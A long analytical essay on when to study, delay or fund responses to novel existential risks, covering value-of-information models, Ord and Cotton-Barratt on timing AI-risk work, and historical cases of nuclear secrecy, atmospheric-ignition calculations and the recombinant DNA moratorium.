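The figure of 1,000 leaves out the future lives that an existential catastrophe would prevent, and people disagree about how to value those lives. If the loss from a catastrophe is above 2,000, the best policy without a study is to give up the technology, at a loss of 300. A perfect study then saves 240, however large the loss from a catastrophe is, because the government would have avoided the catastrophe anyway. The study gives the government the chance to keep a technology that may be harmless.

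An imperfect study is less useful when the possible loss is very large. After an all-clear from the study that misses one real danger in ten, there is still a 6.25% chance that the danger is real. Going ahead is reasonable if the loss is 1,000, but if it is a million, the government should ignore the all-clear. If the loss is infinite, every policy that leaves any chance of catastrophe has an infinite expected loss, so a 1% risk comes out as bad as a 50% one. Anyone who uses this method for extinction must therefore choose a finite figure, and that choice may determine the answer.

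### Waiting in order to learn

A government can also learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this for irreversible development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. People can build on wild land next year if they leave it alone this year, but they can't easily make built-up land wild again. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value* and the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying commitment to an irreversible action.

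Suppose the truth about the technology will come out in five years without any study, and delaying the technology until then means a loss of 40. Going ahead now, with the programme, means a loss of 200. A government that forgets it will learn something assumes it would do the same thing later, so it puts the loss from waiting at 40 + 200 = 240 and goes ahead now. One that expects to learn puts the loss from waiting at 40 + 60 = 100, where 60 is the loss when it can act on what it has learned, so it waits.

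The prospect of learning makes waiting better by 140, but it improves the government's final result by only 100, from 200 to 100. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision, though the second bounds the first. Some of his conclusions change if development can happen by degrees, as it can with many technologies.

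Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". This assumption is doubtful for a novel risk. If nobody studies the danger during the five years, the government will have paid 40 for a delay and learned nothing. A pause is then worth only as much as the research done during it. People can learn about some dangers only by building the technology, so a pause would stop the learning too.

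Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that some equipment, such as fishing boats, has only one use, so its owners can't easily convert it if their plans change. A government has the same problem if it builds specialised defences against a danger that turns out not to exist. The reasons for delaying a dangerous technology can therefore also be reasons for delaying an expensive response to it, and a cheap early study helps with both decisions.

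### Ord's case for delay, and for haste

Researchers must also decide when to do their own work. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn later that another risk was more serious, that she chose an unimportant part of this one, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. She couldn't have known this when she started, but she could have relied less on luck by waiting. Because of this nearsightedness, Ord thinks an hour of work against a distant threat is worth more the later it is done, other things being equal.

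He then gives four reasons why other things are not equal. *Course setting* means noticing that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. A movement that is training the wrong specialists wastes less effort if it notices in its second year than in its twentieth. *Self-improvement* means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. Students take their degrees at the start of a career so that they have longer to use them, and an organisation has the same reason to fix its management early.

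*Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year will buy twice as much work in two or three decades. Ord thinks recruitment can do far better for a while, and that one hour spent on it early could well bring a hundred hours of work later. He warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart.

*Serial depth* means that some work has stages that people can't do at the same time. Builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Deep research may be similar, but Ord is least sure of this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how much longer research might need.

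The size of these effects is guesswork. Ord guesses that specific research might lose nine-tenths of its value by coming too early, and he thinks it quite plausible that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if people do it now. If those numbers are right, early researchers should mostly recruit, train and plan rather than work on the risk itself.

But Ord makes an exception for research that tests whether a risk is credible, and this exception matters a great deal for a new risk. He also allows for early research that makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. He counts both as means to course setting or growth. In the invented example, the study that costs 5 is course setting and the programme that costs 100 is direct work, so by his argument the study should come first.

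An early reader of Ord's essay thought he had still undervalued direct work. The reader argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while those who only talk about research attract more talkers. Researchers also learn things by working on a concrete problem that they wouldn't learn by planning. Both points make it harder to separate the study from the programme, since people often discover what the problem is by trying to solve it.

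In January 2026 an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord's essay had appeared, asked readers whether the past decade's effort had gone to the right things. The few who answered mostly favoured more growth and less research, though one admitted to questioning "a pretty marked success". There were too few replies to settle the question, and people who stay on a movement's forum for a decade are probably inclined to value the movement.

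Rozendal and his co-authors expect the returns to research on a question to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the problems are vague and tangled together. It speeds up as each result suggests new questions, and slows again when only hard questions are left. In the log-uniform model, by contrast, the first units of work inside the range are the most valuable. The two views conflict less than they seem to if the first researchers on a topic mainly make other people's work more productive, since the log-uniform model leaves out that benefit. Rozendal and his co-authors offer no data for the curve, and they wrote the article partly to explain why they were founding an organisation to do strategy research.

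### Preparing for an early arrival

Ord treats the threat as distant, but people seldom know how distant it is. Cotton-Barratt worked out what that uncertainty implies for AI. He compared "soon" scenarios, in which human-level AI arrives within twenty years, with "later" ones, in which it arrives in the fifty years after that.

He first assumed that work done now has no effect on how much work others do. The value of a little extra work on a scenario is then the product of its probability, p, the relevance of present work to it, n, and the extra chance of success. Under the log-uniform model, this last term is inversely proportional to r, all the work that people will do on the scenario before they need the answer. Dividing the value for soon by the value for later gives

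value of soon work / value of later work = (p soon / p later) × (n soon / n later) × (r later / r soon)

Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a later one, that people could aim their work at it 1.5 times as well, and that it would receive a tenth as much total effort. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so by these estimates direct work on an early arrival was about three times as valuable as direct work on a later one.

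His second calculation assumes the opposite, that work attracts more work. If a field grows exponentially, adding 1% to everything done so far leaves its total 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same however large the field has become, so the date of arrival no longer matters. The value of a given amount of work then depends on how much is needed to add 1%, which is less in a field where people have done less. The median estimate was that the later scenarios had so far received three times as much work as the soon ones. The value of work on the soon scenarios relative to the later ones is therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenarios about 1.5 times as valuable.

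Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two calculations. The inputs are weak evidence. Eight colleagues estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without one. The first calculation gives about 0.12 with all the lowest answers and 153 with all the highest. He acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He still thought the models showed that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, which is true of the medians but not of the extreme answers.

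The method offers funders a lesson that doesn't depend on those guesses. Cotton-Barratt notes that when the amount of future work, r, is uncertain, one should average 1/r rather than r. Suppose others will do either 10 or 1,000 researcher-years, with even odds. A funder who used the average, 505, would undervalue an extra researcher-year by a factor of about 25, because nearly all of its value lies in the case where others do only 10.

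He also thought people would neglect early scenarios without some deliberate correction. If a danger has a 1% chance of coming soon, the people who prepare for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100, and in hindsight the chance will seem to have been close to zero. Few researchers want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time.

### Money that can wait

A funder can save money and earn interest on it, which researchers can't do with their time. If savings earn 5% a year, 100 today becomes 105 next year, but the 105 is useless if the danger arrives first. The interest offsets that risk when the chance of arrival is about 4.8% a year. The funder should spend now if the chance is higher and save if it is lower, provided that a given sum buys equally useful work in either year.

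That proviso is unrealistic. A field can't absorb all of a large fund in one year without wasting much of it, so the funder should spread the spending out. Influence over a technology may get more expensive as companies and governments start to compete for it, so there is reason to buy it early. Some savings would be very useful if a reliable warning came shortly before the danger, as long as money could still buy anything in the time left. If success depends on a threshold that the fund is far from reaching, the funder may do best to save and bet on the danger arriving late. A funder can put these effects into equations and solve for the best rate of spending, but the solution will be no more reliable than the guesses about each effect.

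It also assumes that a single funder controls the money. Where there are several, each one's best choice depends on how the others will respond. In the earlier example, their response matters about as much as the size of the grant. Ten researcher-years on top of other people's 100 added about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of success. If the others respond by cutting five researcher-years of their own work, the gain falls to 0.7 points. If the grant persuades them to add ten, the gain rises to 2.6 points.

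A patient funder may therefore hold back and let impatient ones spend first, and if everyone reasons this way, too little research happens early. A funder who provides nearly all the money can treat this as an optimisation problem, but a small funder has to account for what the others will do. Game-theoretic models also become very hard to solve as they become more realistic, so a model that describes research in detail will usually have to leave out the other funders.

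### Planning without a date

By 2026 people disagreed about whether to plan for the possible arrival of powerful AI in a few years or a few decades. In March of that year Ord argued against framing the question as a choice between the two. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI to advance quickly, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave it only a 27% chance of happening by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within twelve years means about 5.6% a year. That is just above the break-even rate for a fund earning 5%, so on Ord's median the simple rule for money gives no strong advice.

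Ord does not think people can wait for the uncertainty to clear, because they are unlikely to learn the date until the events have begun, when only the crudest responses will be left. This removes much of the option value of delay, which depends on the information arriving while people can still use it.

Ord recommends preparing somewhat more for an early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone further and are betting on an early date. He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have its effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses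 that it is still their best option about half the time after accounting for the risk of being too late.

The calculation is more favourable to slow projects than people might expect, because the best option is often several times as good as the next. But Ord mentions that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This raises the value of direct work now, sometimes by more than the risk of being late lowers the value of slow work. His 2014 essay set this effect aside, but it decides the result of Cotton-Barratt's first calculation.

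### Leaving the work to machines

Nearsightedness is a reason to wait for better information. AI adds another, because it may greatly reduce the effort that research takes. *Which questions can't we punt* (2026) considers which parts of AI strategy people can leave for later. It defines an early period that ends shortly after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times its present level, and guesses that this will take about five years. On this view, people should now study the decisions they will face during this period. They should take a brief first look at questions such as how to govern space or how to align a superintelligence, in case the forecast is wrong, and then usually postpone them.

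A commenter on the essay accepted the argument for cases where the later work is certain, then worked out what happens when it is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that others will do more than a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that they will do no more than now. Extra work today keeps less than a hundredth of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so on average it is worth about half as much as it would be if there were no chance of abundant later work. This is the averaging of 1/r again. If the chance of abundant later work is 90%, about a tenth of the value is left.

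The commenter concluded that the prospect of automation should influence which topics researchers choose but shouldn't rule any out, since one project is often more than twice as good as another. If returns are logarithmic, a question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as an equally important one that won't become redundant, and a question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

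Owen, defending the essay, accepted the mathematics but not how it was used. He argued that if work today matters only in worlds where the machines fail to help, people should plan for those worlds, which may be worse and may give a researcher more or less influence. He also thought that confidence above 90% could be reasonable. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space before anyone reached the moon. The commenter still doubted that many questions deserve such confidence, because the help might come too late, stay inside a company, or be better at engineering than at philosophy.

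The dispute is about AI strategy, which consists almost entirely of thinking. Another reader observed that physical preparations, such as systems for detecting and resisting biological threats, involve delays that no amount of thinking removes. People have to build these systems before the danger comes. The argument for postponement is therefore weaker for most new risks than for AI strategy, though cheap automated thinking might still help people choose what to build.

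Whether to act now or later also depends on how early and late work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* questions the claim that most of the important safety work will happen at the last moment and that present work is marginal. If early and late work simply add together, 100 units now and 10,000 later make 10,100, and a 10% increase in the early work raises the total by only about 0.1%. If later work multiplies the early work, the same increase raises the final result by 10%. A routine experiment probably adds to later work, while a good definition of the problem probably multiplies it, so there is a stronger case for postponing the experiment.

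David Demitri Africa's advice to funders fits this distinction. He argues that as research becomes cheaper to carry out, people who can choose good directions become more valuable, and he wants funders to favour them over additional people to carry out the work. In 2026 he thought AI could help suggest ways to formalise a safety concern. He also predicted, though this could soon be out of date, that for at least eighteen months humans would still have to judge whether a formalisation captured the right thing.

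The later labour must also go to the right problems. *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* suggests that AI agents could one day take up early researchers' unfinished projects. The people directing the agents would have to think the projects worth pursuing, so early researchers would need to spend some of their time winning that support. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, an interview with a researcher on AI risk, questions whether companies will turn their AI systems to safety research when the time comes, as they say they will. At the time of the interview, none had committed to redirecting a specific fraction of that labour, and competition would tempt them to use it to make AI more capable. The automated work could also be unsafe or wrong, which *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats as a serious possibility.

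### Why the information may not arrive by itself

The arguments for delay rely on somebody learning in the meantime. Currie gives reasons to think that ordinary science won't do this well for existential risks, starting with the incentives of a scientific career. Scientists depend on their peers for funding, publication and jobs, so they have reason to choose questions their peers already respect. Grant committees ask for definite goals, which open-ended exploration doesn't have. The leader of a large laboratory who backs an eccentric idea also risks the careers of everyone who works there.

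Competition for posts makes the gamble worse. Currie cites a report in *Nature* that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. Researchers who work across disciplines often have to publish in less prestigious journals. The philosopher Huw Price calls some subjects "reputation traps", because even considering them with an open mind damages a scientist's reputation. Warning about one's own field can also make it look dangerous, and funders and new researchers may then leave.

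This may not matter where a methodical search works well, but Currie thinks existential risks are different because nobody knows all the sources of danger or which disciplines will prove relevant. The systems involved are also hard to isolate. An extreme solar flare, for example, would disrupt satellites, trade, health and politics together, and each would affect the others. He compares existential risk researchers to palaeontologists, who make progress from scant evidence by telling speculative stories about the past and then looking for traces that would test them.

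A community of cautious scientists can still search widely if its members start from very different beliefs. Currie draws on models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Scientists who see all of each other's results may settle on the worse method too early, while those who see fewer are more likely to keep trying both. A new field with a dozen members who all read the same papers could easily make this mistake, so a funder might do well to support a few groups that have little contact.

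Currie's argument is general, and he expects exceptions to it. He offers his list of causes as a first attempt. But if he is even partly right, the information that would justify waiting is less likely to arrive while people wait, and funders who want it will have to offer terms that ordinary grants don't. When Currie wrote, the National Science Foundation in the United States already had grants for exploratory research, and the journal *PLOS ONE* published any result that its reviewers judged methodologically sound, whether or not they found it important.

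## Nuclear weapons before they existed, 1933 to 1946

In 1933 Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, began to consider whether people could release the energy in atomic nuclei, a question few of his peers respected. He realised that they might if some nucleus gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it. Each of the two could strike another nucleus, so the number of reactions would double at every step, growing from one to more than 10²¹ after seventy doublings.

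### A patent on an unknown reaction

Szilárd did not know of any nucleus that behaved in this way. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilárd's 1934 patent was conditional: if such a reaction existed, it could be made to sustain itself and release a great deal of energy. Szilárd wanted to fire neutrons at many materials, starting with iridium, which is fifteen elements away from uranium. He wasn't thinking of fission, the splitting of a nucleus. Wellerstein thinks other physicists had some reason to see him as a crank, because no experiment supported his ideas and several of them were wrong.

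The British War Office refused to keep Szilárd's patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in February 1936, according to AI Impacts. Wellerstein believes Szilárd used the patent to interest British officials in paying for research and never expected it to stop the Germans. Grace's 2015 study does not settle what his purpose was. According to MIRI's summary, she concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

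Szilárd's five years of thought helped him when news of fission reached him in January 1939, because he saw at once that it might be the reaction he had been looking for. But an earlier success might have been a disaster, since research on whether the hazard was real could also have helped to create it. According to Physics World, Szilárd was later glad that he had not begun his search in Britain, because it might have given Germany the bomb first.

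### The campaign for secrecy

In 1935, before there was much to hide, Szilárd suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists should share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) draws on letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Leading British physicists thought Szilárd's chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the form he then imagined. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

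In early 1939 Szilárd tried again at Columbia University, where Enrico Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely possibility and to Szilárd meant taking precautions in case it came true.

On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might soon send a cable about withholding results. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French physicists assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

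The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing, and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. Szilárd and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would abide by a majority vote. He lost the vote and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

Szilárd's friends then proposed a more careful scheme to other laboratories. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but drafted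 a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to comply.

Joliot-Curie refused. He and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, later gave several reasons, which Weart lists. They believed in open science, and they expected somebody else to publish if they didn't. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power, which they thought much more likely than a bomb. As far as they knew, the only people behind the scheme were two refugees at the edge of the Columbia group. An American news release also seemed to show that the secret was already out, because its writer had confused the neutrons that matter for a chain reaction with a harmless kind.

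On 7 April the French submitted a paper estimating that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many readers that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and Soviet physicists may have done so for the same reason.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, connects this with the "unilateralist's curse". If any one of several people can act alone, whoever views the action most favourably decides for everyone. If ten laboratories decide independently and each has a 90% chance of keeping silent, the chance that all ten do so is only 35%. Fermi avoided the problem by accepting the vote, but Joliot-Curie had not taken part in one.

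Szilárd kept pressing for secrecy after war began in Europe. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publication, since they had the most to lose. That spring Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which reactor builders needed to know. He lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded him to keep it secret.

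In June two Berkeley physicists published a sensitive result because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within a few weeks his committee, with no government involvement, controlled what American physicists published on the subject.

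### What the secrecy achieved

Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average over the ways events might have gone. In MIRI's summary, she adds that they may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

Weart gives more weight to the carbon measurement. Later in 1940, German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful, so they turned to a much scarcer material and never obtained enough of it. If Fermi had published, they might have found their mistake, but they might also have missed his paper. Ord points out that several important results did appear in prominent journals, including Soviet work on carbon, and that scientists in rival programmes seem not to have noticed them. Soviet scientists did notice that well-known American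 physicists had stopped publishing, and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Szilárd had more lasting influence on how physicists handled secrets. Wellerstein thinks his campaign for secrecy got them used to reviewing papers for security, a practice that the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, later took over. The physicists expected the secrecy to be temporary, but much of it became permanent.

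His best-known action, the letter to Roosevelt, may have mattered less. It led to a committee, but Grace found no sign that the committee caused the American programme to speed up later. Wellerstein credits that to a British report of 1941 and to a visitor who came to ask why the Americans had ignored it.

### Could an explosion ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear explosives. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Teller raised the fear there that a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. He was worried about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires an extremely high temperature. A nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything before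 it on Earth. If fusion in the hot air released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would keep spreading.

A fire goes out when it loses heat faster than burning supplies it, and the physicists asked whether hot air would do the same. Fusing nuclei would supply the energy. Electrons would take up part of it in collisions, and fast electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. Air is very transparent to this radiation, so the energy would escape. At any temperature, one can therefore compare two rates:

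safety factor = energy lost by radiation per second / energy gained from fusion per second

If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, hot air always cools and the reaction dies out. If it drops below 1 at some temperature, the air has an ignition point.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this comparison in LA-602, a Los Alamos report of August 1946. They concentrated on nitrogen because oxygen and the other main gases in air have more stable nuclei and would yield little energy. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the energy gain by assuming that nearly every direct hit caused a reaction and that each reaction released a large amount of energy. Even so, they found that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear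 of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at the highest temperatures the losses exceeded the gains by only a small factor. The three physicists thought that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air so much. They argued that another loss would then become important, because radiation crossing a very large fireball would collide with hot electrons, gain energy from them and carry it away.

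"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", written a year after the first bomb test, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but could not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning". It also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. The paper called for further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

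Later physicists did some of that work. Michael Wiescher told Advanced Science News that the fear of igniting the atmosphere led people to measure fusion reactions and understand them better. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California concluded that no explosion could start a self-spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. Such a reaction could spread through the oceans only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and somebody set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

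### What people remembered

The best-known stories about the wartime discussions are recollections. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, later described a lakeside conversation in which Oppenheimer told him of the danger, and Nautilus follows his account. Compton also recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, gave his version in a 1991 interview, which Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, remembered that Werner Heisenberg would not give a final answer when asked whether a fission reaction might continue without limit. These men were describing private conversations long afterwards, though they may all have remembered correctly.

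LA-602 does not put the chance of catastrophe at three in a million, although some later accounts say the physicists went ahead with the test because they had reduced it to that figure. Its safety factor is a ratio of two rates, and nobody can convert it into a probability without judging how likely the physics is to be wrong. Teller's October 1945 letter to Fermi is better evidence of what the physicists thought. In it, Teller saw "not the remotest possibility" that a future hydrogen bomb would ignite the air, but added that the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

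### When the calculation may be wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States conducted the Castle Bravo nuclear test in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the device's designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They had assumed that one material would be inert, but a reaction in it supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

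Ord uses this test to question whether the ignition calculation was reliable enough to risk the world on. He thinks people should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error. Yet the same laboratory made a major error in 1954, in a calculation that had taken longer and drew on better knowledge of fusion.

Comparing LA-602 with Castle Bravo is not quite fair to LA-602. Castle Bravo is famous because the prediction failed, and its designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas LA-602 used exaggerated figures to find an upper limit. But exaggerated figures protect only against errors in the processes that a calculation includes, and don't help if it leaves a process out. The designers of Castle Bravo left one out, and LA-602's remark about a "less simple mode of burning" allowed for the possibility that it had too.

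Ord and colleagues turn this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report gives only the chance of X if A is true. The full chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The chance of both a flawed argument and a catastrophe is then one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the reported one.

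The total is never smaller than this second term. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the safety of particle physics. If the report in the example had given 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the risk would still be about one in a million.

One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. Arguments can also fail at three levels:

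- *Theory.* Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
- *Model.* The designers of Castle Bravo understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction.
- *Calculation.* NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

Long arguments have more chances for error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, physicists used an argument of about thirty steps to show that the chance of it producing a form of matter that would destroy the planet was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

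The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

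This example supports both sides, because experts missed a serious flaw in an important safety argument but their conclusion held. The formula's P(X | not A) may be tiny, since a flaw in the proof that air can't burn does not cause air to burn. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to give this term. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a reported figure implies too much confidence than for calculating the right one.

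They also answer two objections. The first is that a flaw could also mean the risk is lower than reported. It could, but a risk reported as nearly zero can't be much lower. The second is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of checking could help. They reply that several independent arguments are less likely to all be flawed than any one of them. In the example, a second argument that is just as reliable and fails independently would leave one chance in a million that both are flawed, and would reduce the total risk to about two in a billion. If one flaw in ten affected both arguments, the risk would be about one in ten million.

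The wartime physicists had little of this independence. Secrecy kept outside scientists from checking the ignition calculation, and those who did the work wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that one team could have analysed the problem from scratch while another looked for the strongest reasons to stop. Both could have worked inside the project without breaking secrecy.

### A calculation and an agreement

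A few physicists nearly settled whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because they needed nobody else's consent to work on the question. Where they were unsure, they could deliberately overestimate the danger and check whether the answer was still reassuring. Szilárd had no such margin for error when he tried to persuade physicists to keep fission research secret, because a single refusal defeated his plan.

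Szilárd's years of argument gave physicists a plan for keeping their research secret, but they adopted it because of the war. The 1939 scheme was much like the one he had proposed in 1935, and physicists accepted strict censorship only in June 1940, as German troops were defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier.

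The ignition problem also raised a coordination question. If the calculation left any chance of destroying the world, somebody had to decide whether to accept it. Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to make that decision for everyone else.

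## Recombinant DNA after the Asilomar conference

Biologists in the early 1970s remembered physicists' role in building the atomic bomb. Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the recombinant DNA controversy is one of Grace's main sources, thinks this memory, along with anger over scientists' work for the Vietnam War, influenced how biologists responded to dangers in their own field.

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts a piece of DNA from one organism and joins it to a carrier, often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. The researcher then puts the combined DNA into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which multiplies until billions of cells each hold the foreign gene.

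In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in animals, to bacterial DNA. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan in a course taught by Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought it was. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of Berg's colleagues also wondered whether the altered bacteria might cause cancer years later. Berg cancelled the experiment.

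Berg's method took so much skill that few people could have copied it. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier one at a conference on nucleic acids. His enzyme cut DNA so that it had "sticky" ends, which would join to any other piece cut the same way. Berg later said a high-school class could do it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with Boyer and Stanley Cohen on a cloning experiment that caused both excitement and alarm.

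Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead. David Baltimore, who helped organise the Asilomar conference, told her that the technology surprised him completely. Research on the hazard therefore began after the technology was in use but before any accident.

### What might go wrong

*E. coli* can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a gene put into it might spread. Scientists imagined gut bacteria that made botulinum toxin, passed on antibiotic resistance or gave people cancer. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, considered *E. coli* that could digest cellulose, the fibre in plants. If these bacteria took over the human gut, people would lose the benefit of fibre and might get more bowel disease. A colleague replied that hungry people could then get more energy from plants.

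Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, raised the fear closest to an existential risk. He worried that researchers might give nitrogen-fixing genes to organisms that had never had them, and so disturb the chemical cycles that life depends on. He considered a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but thought a few thousand extra cancer deaths mattered less by comparison.

Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, argued that gut bacteria pick up foreign DNA all the time, so any combination with an advantage would already be common. He concluded that only laboratory workers would be at risk. He was largely right, but biologists did not yet know how freely microbes exchange DNA.

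### The pause and the conference

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Berg told Grace that most of the committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk".

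The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Every laboratory observed it. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that biologists could agree because their field was small and faced less commercial pressure than it would today. The committee had also kept its list short, partly so that others would accept it.

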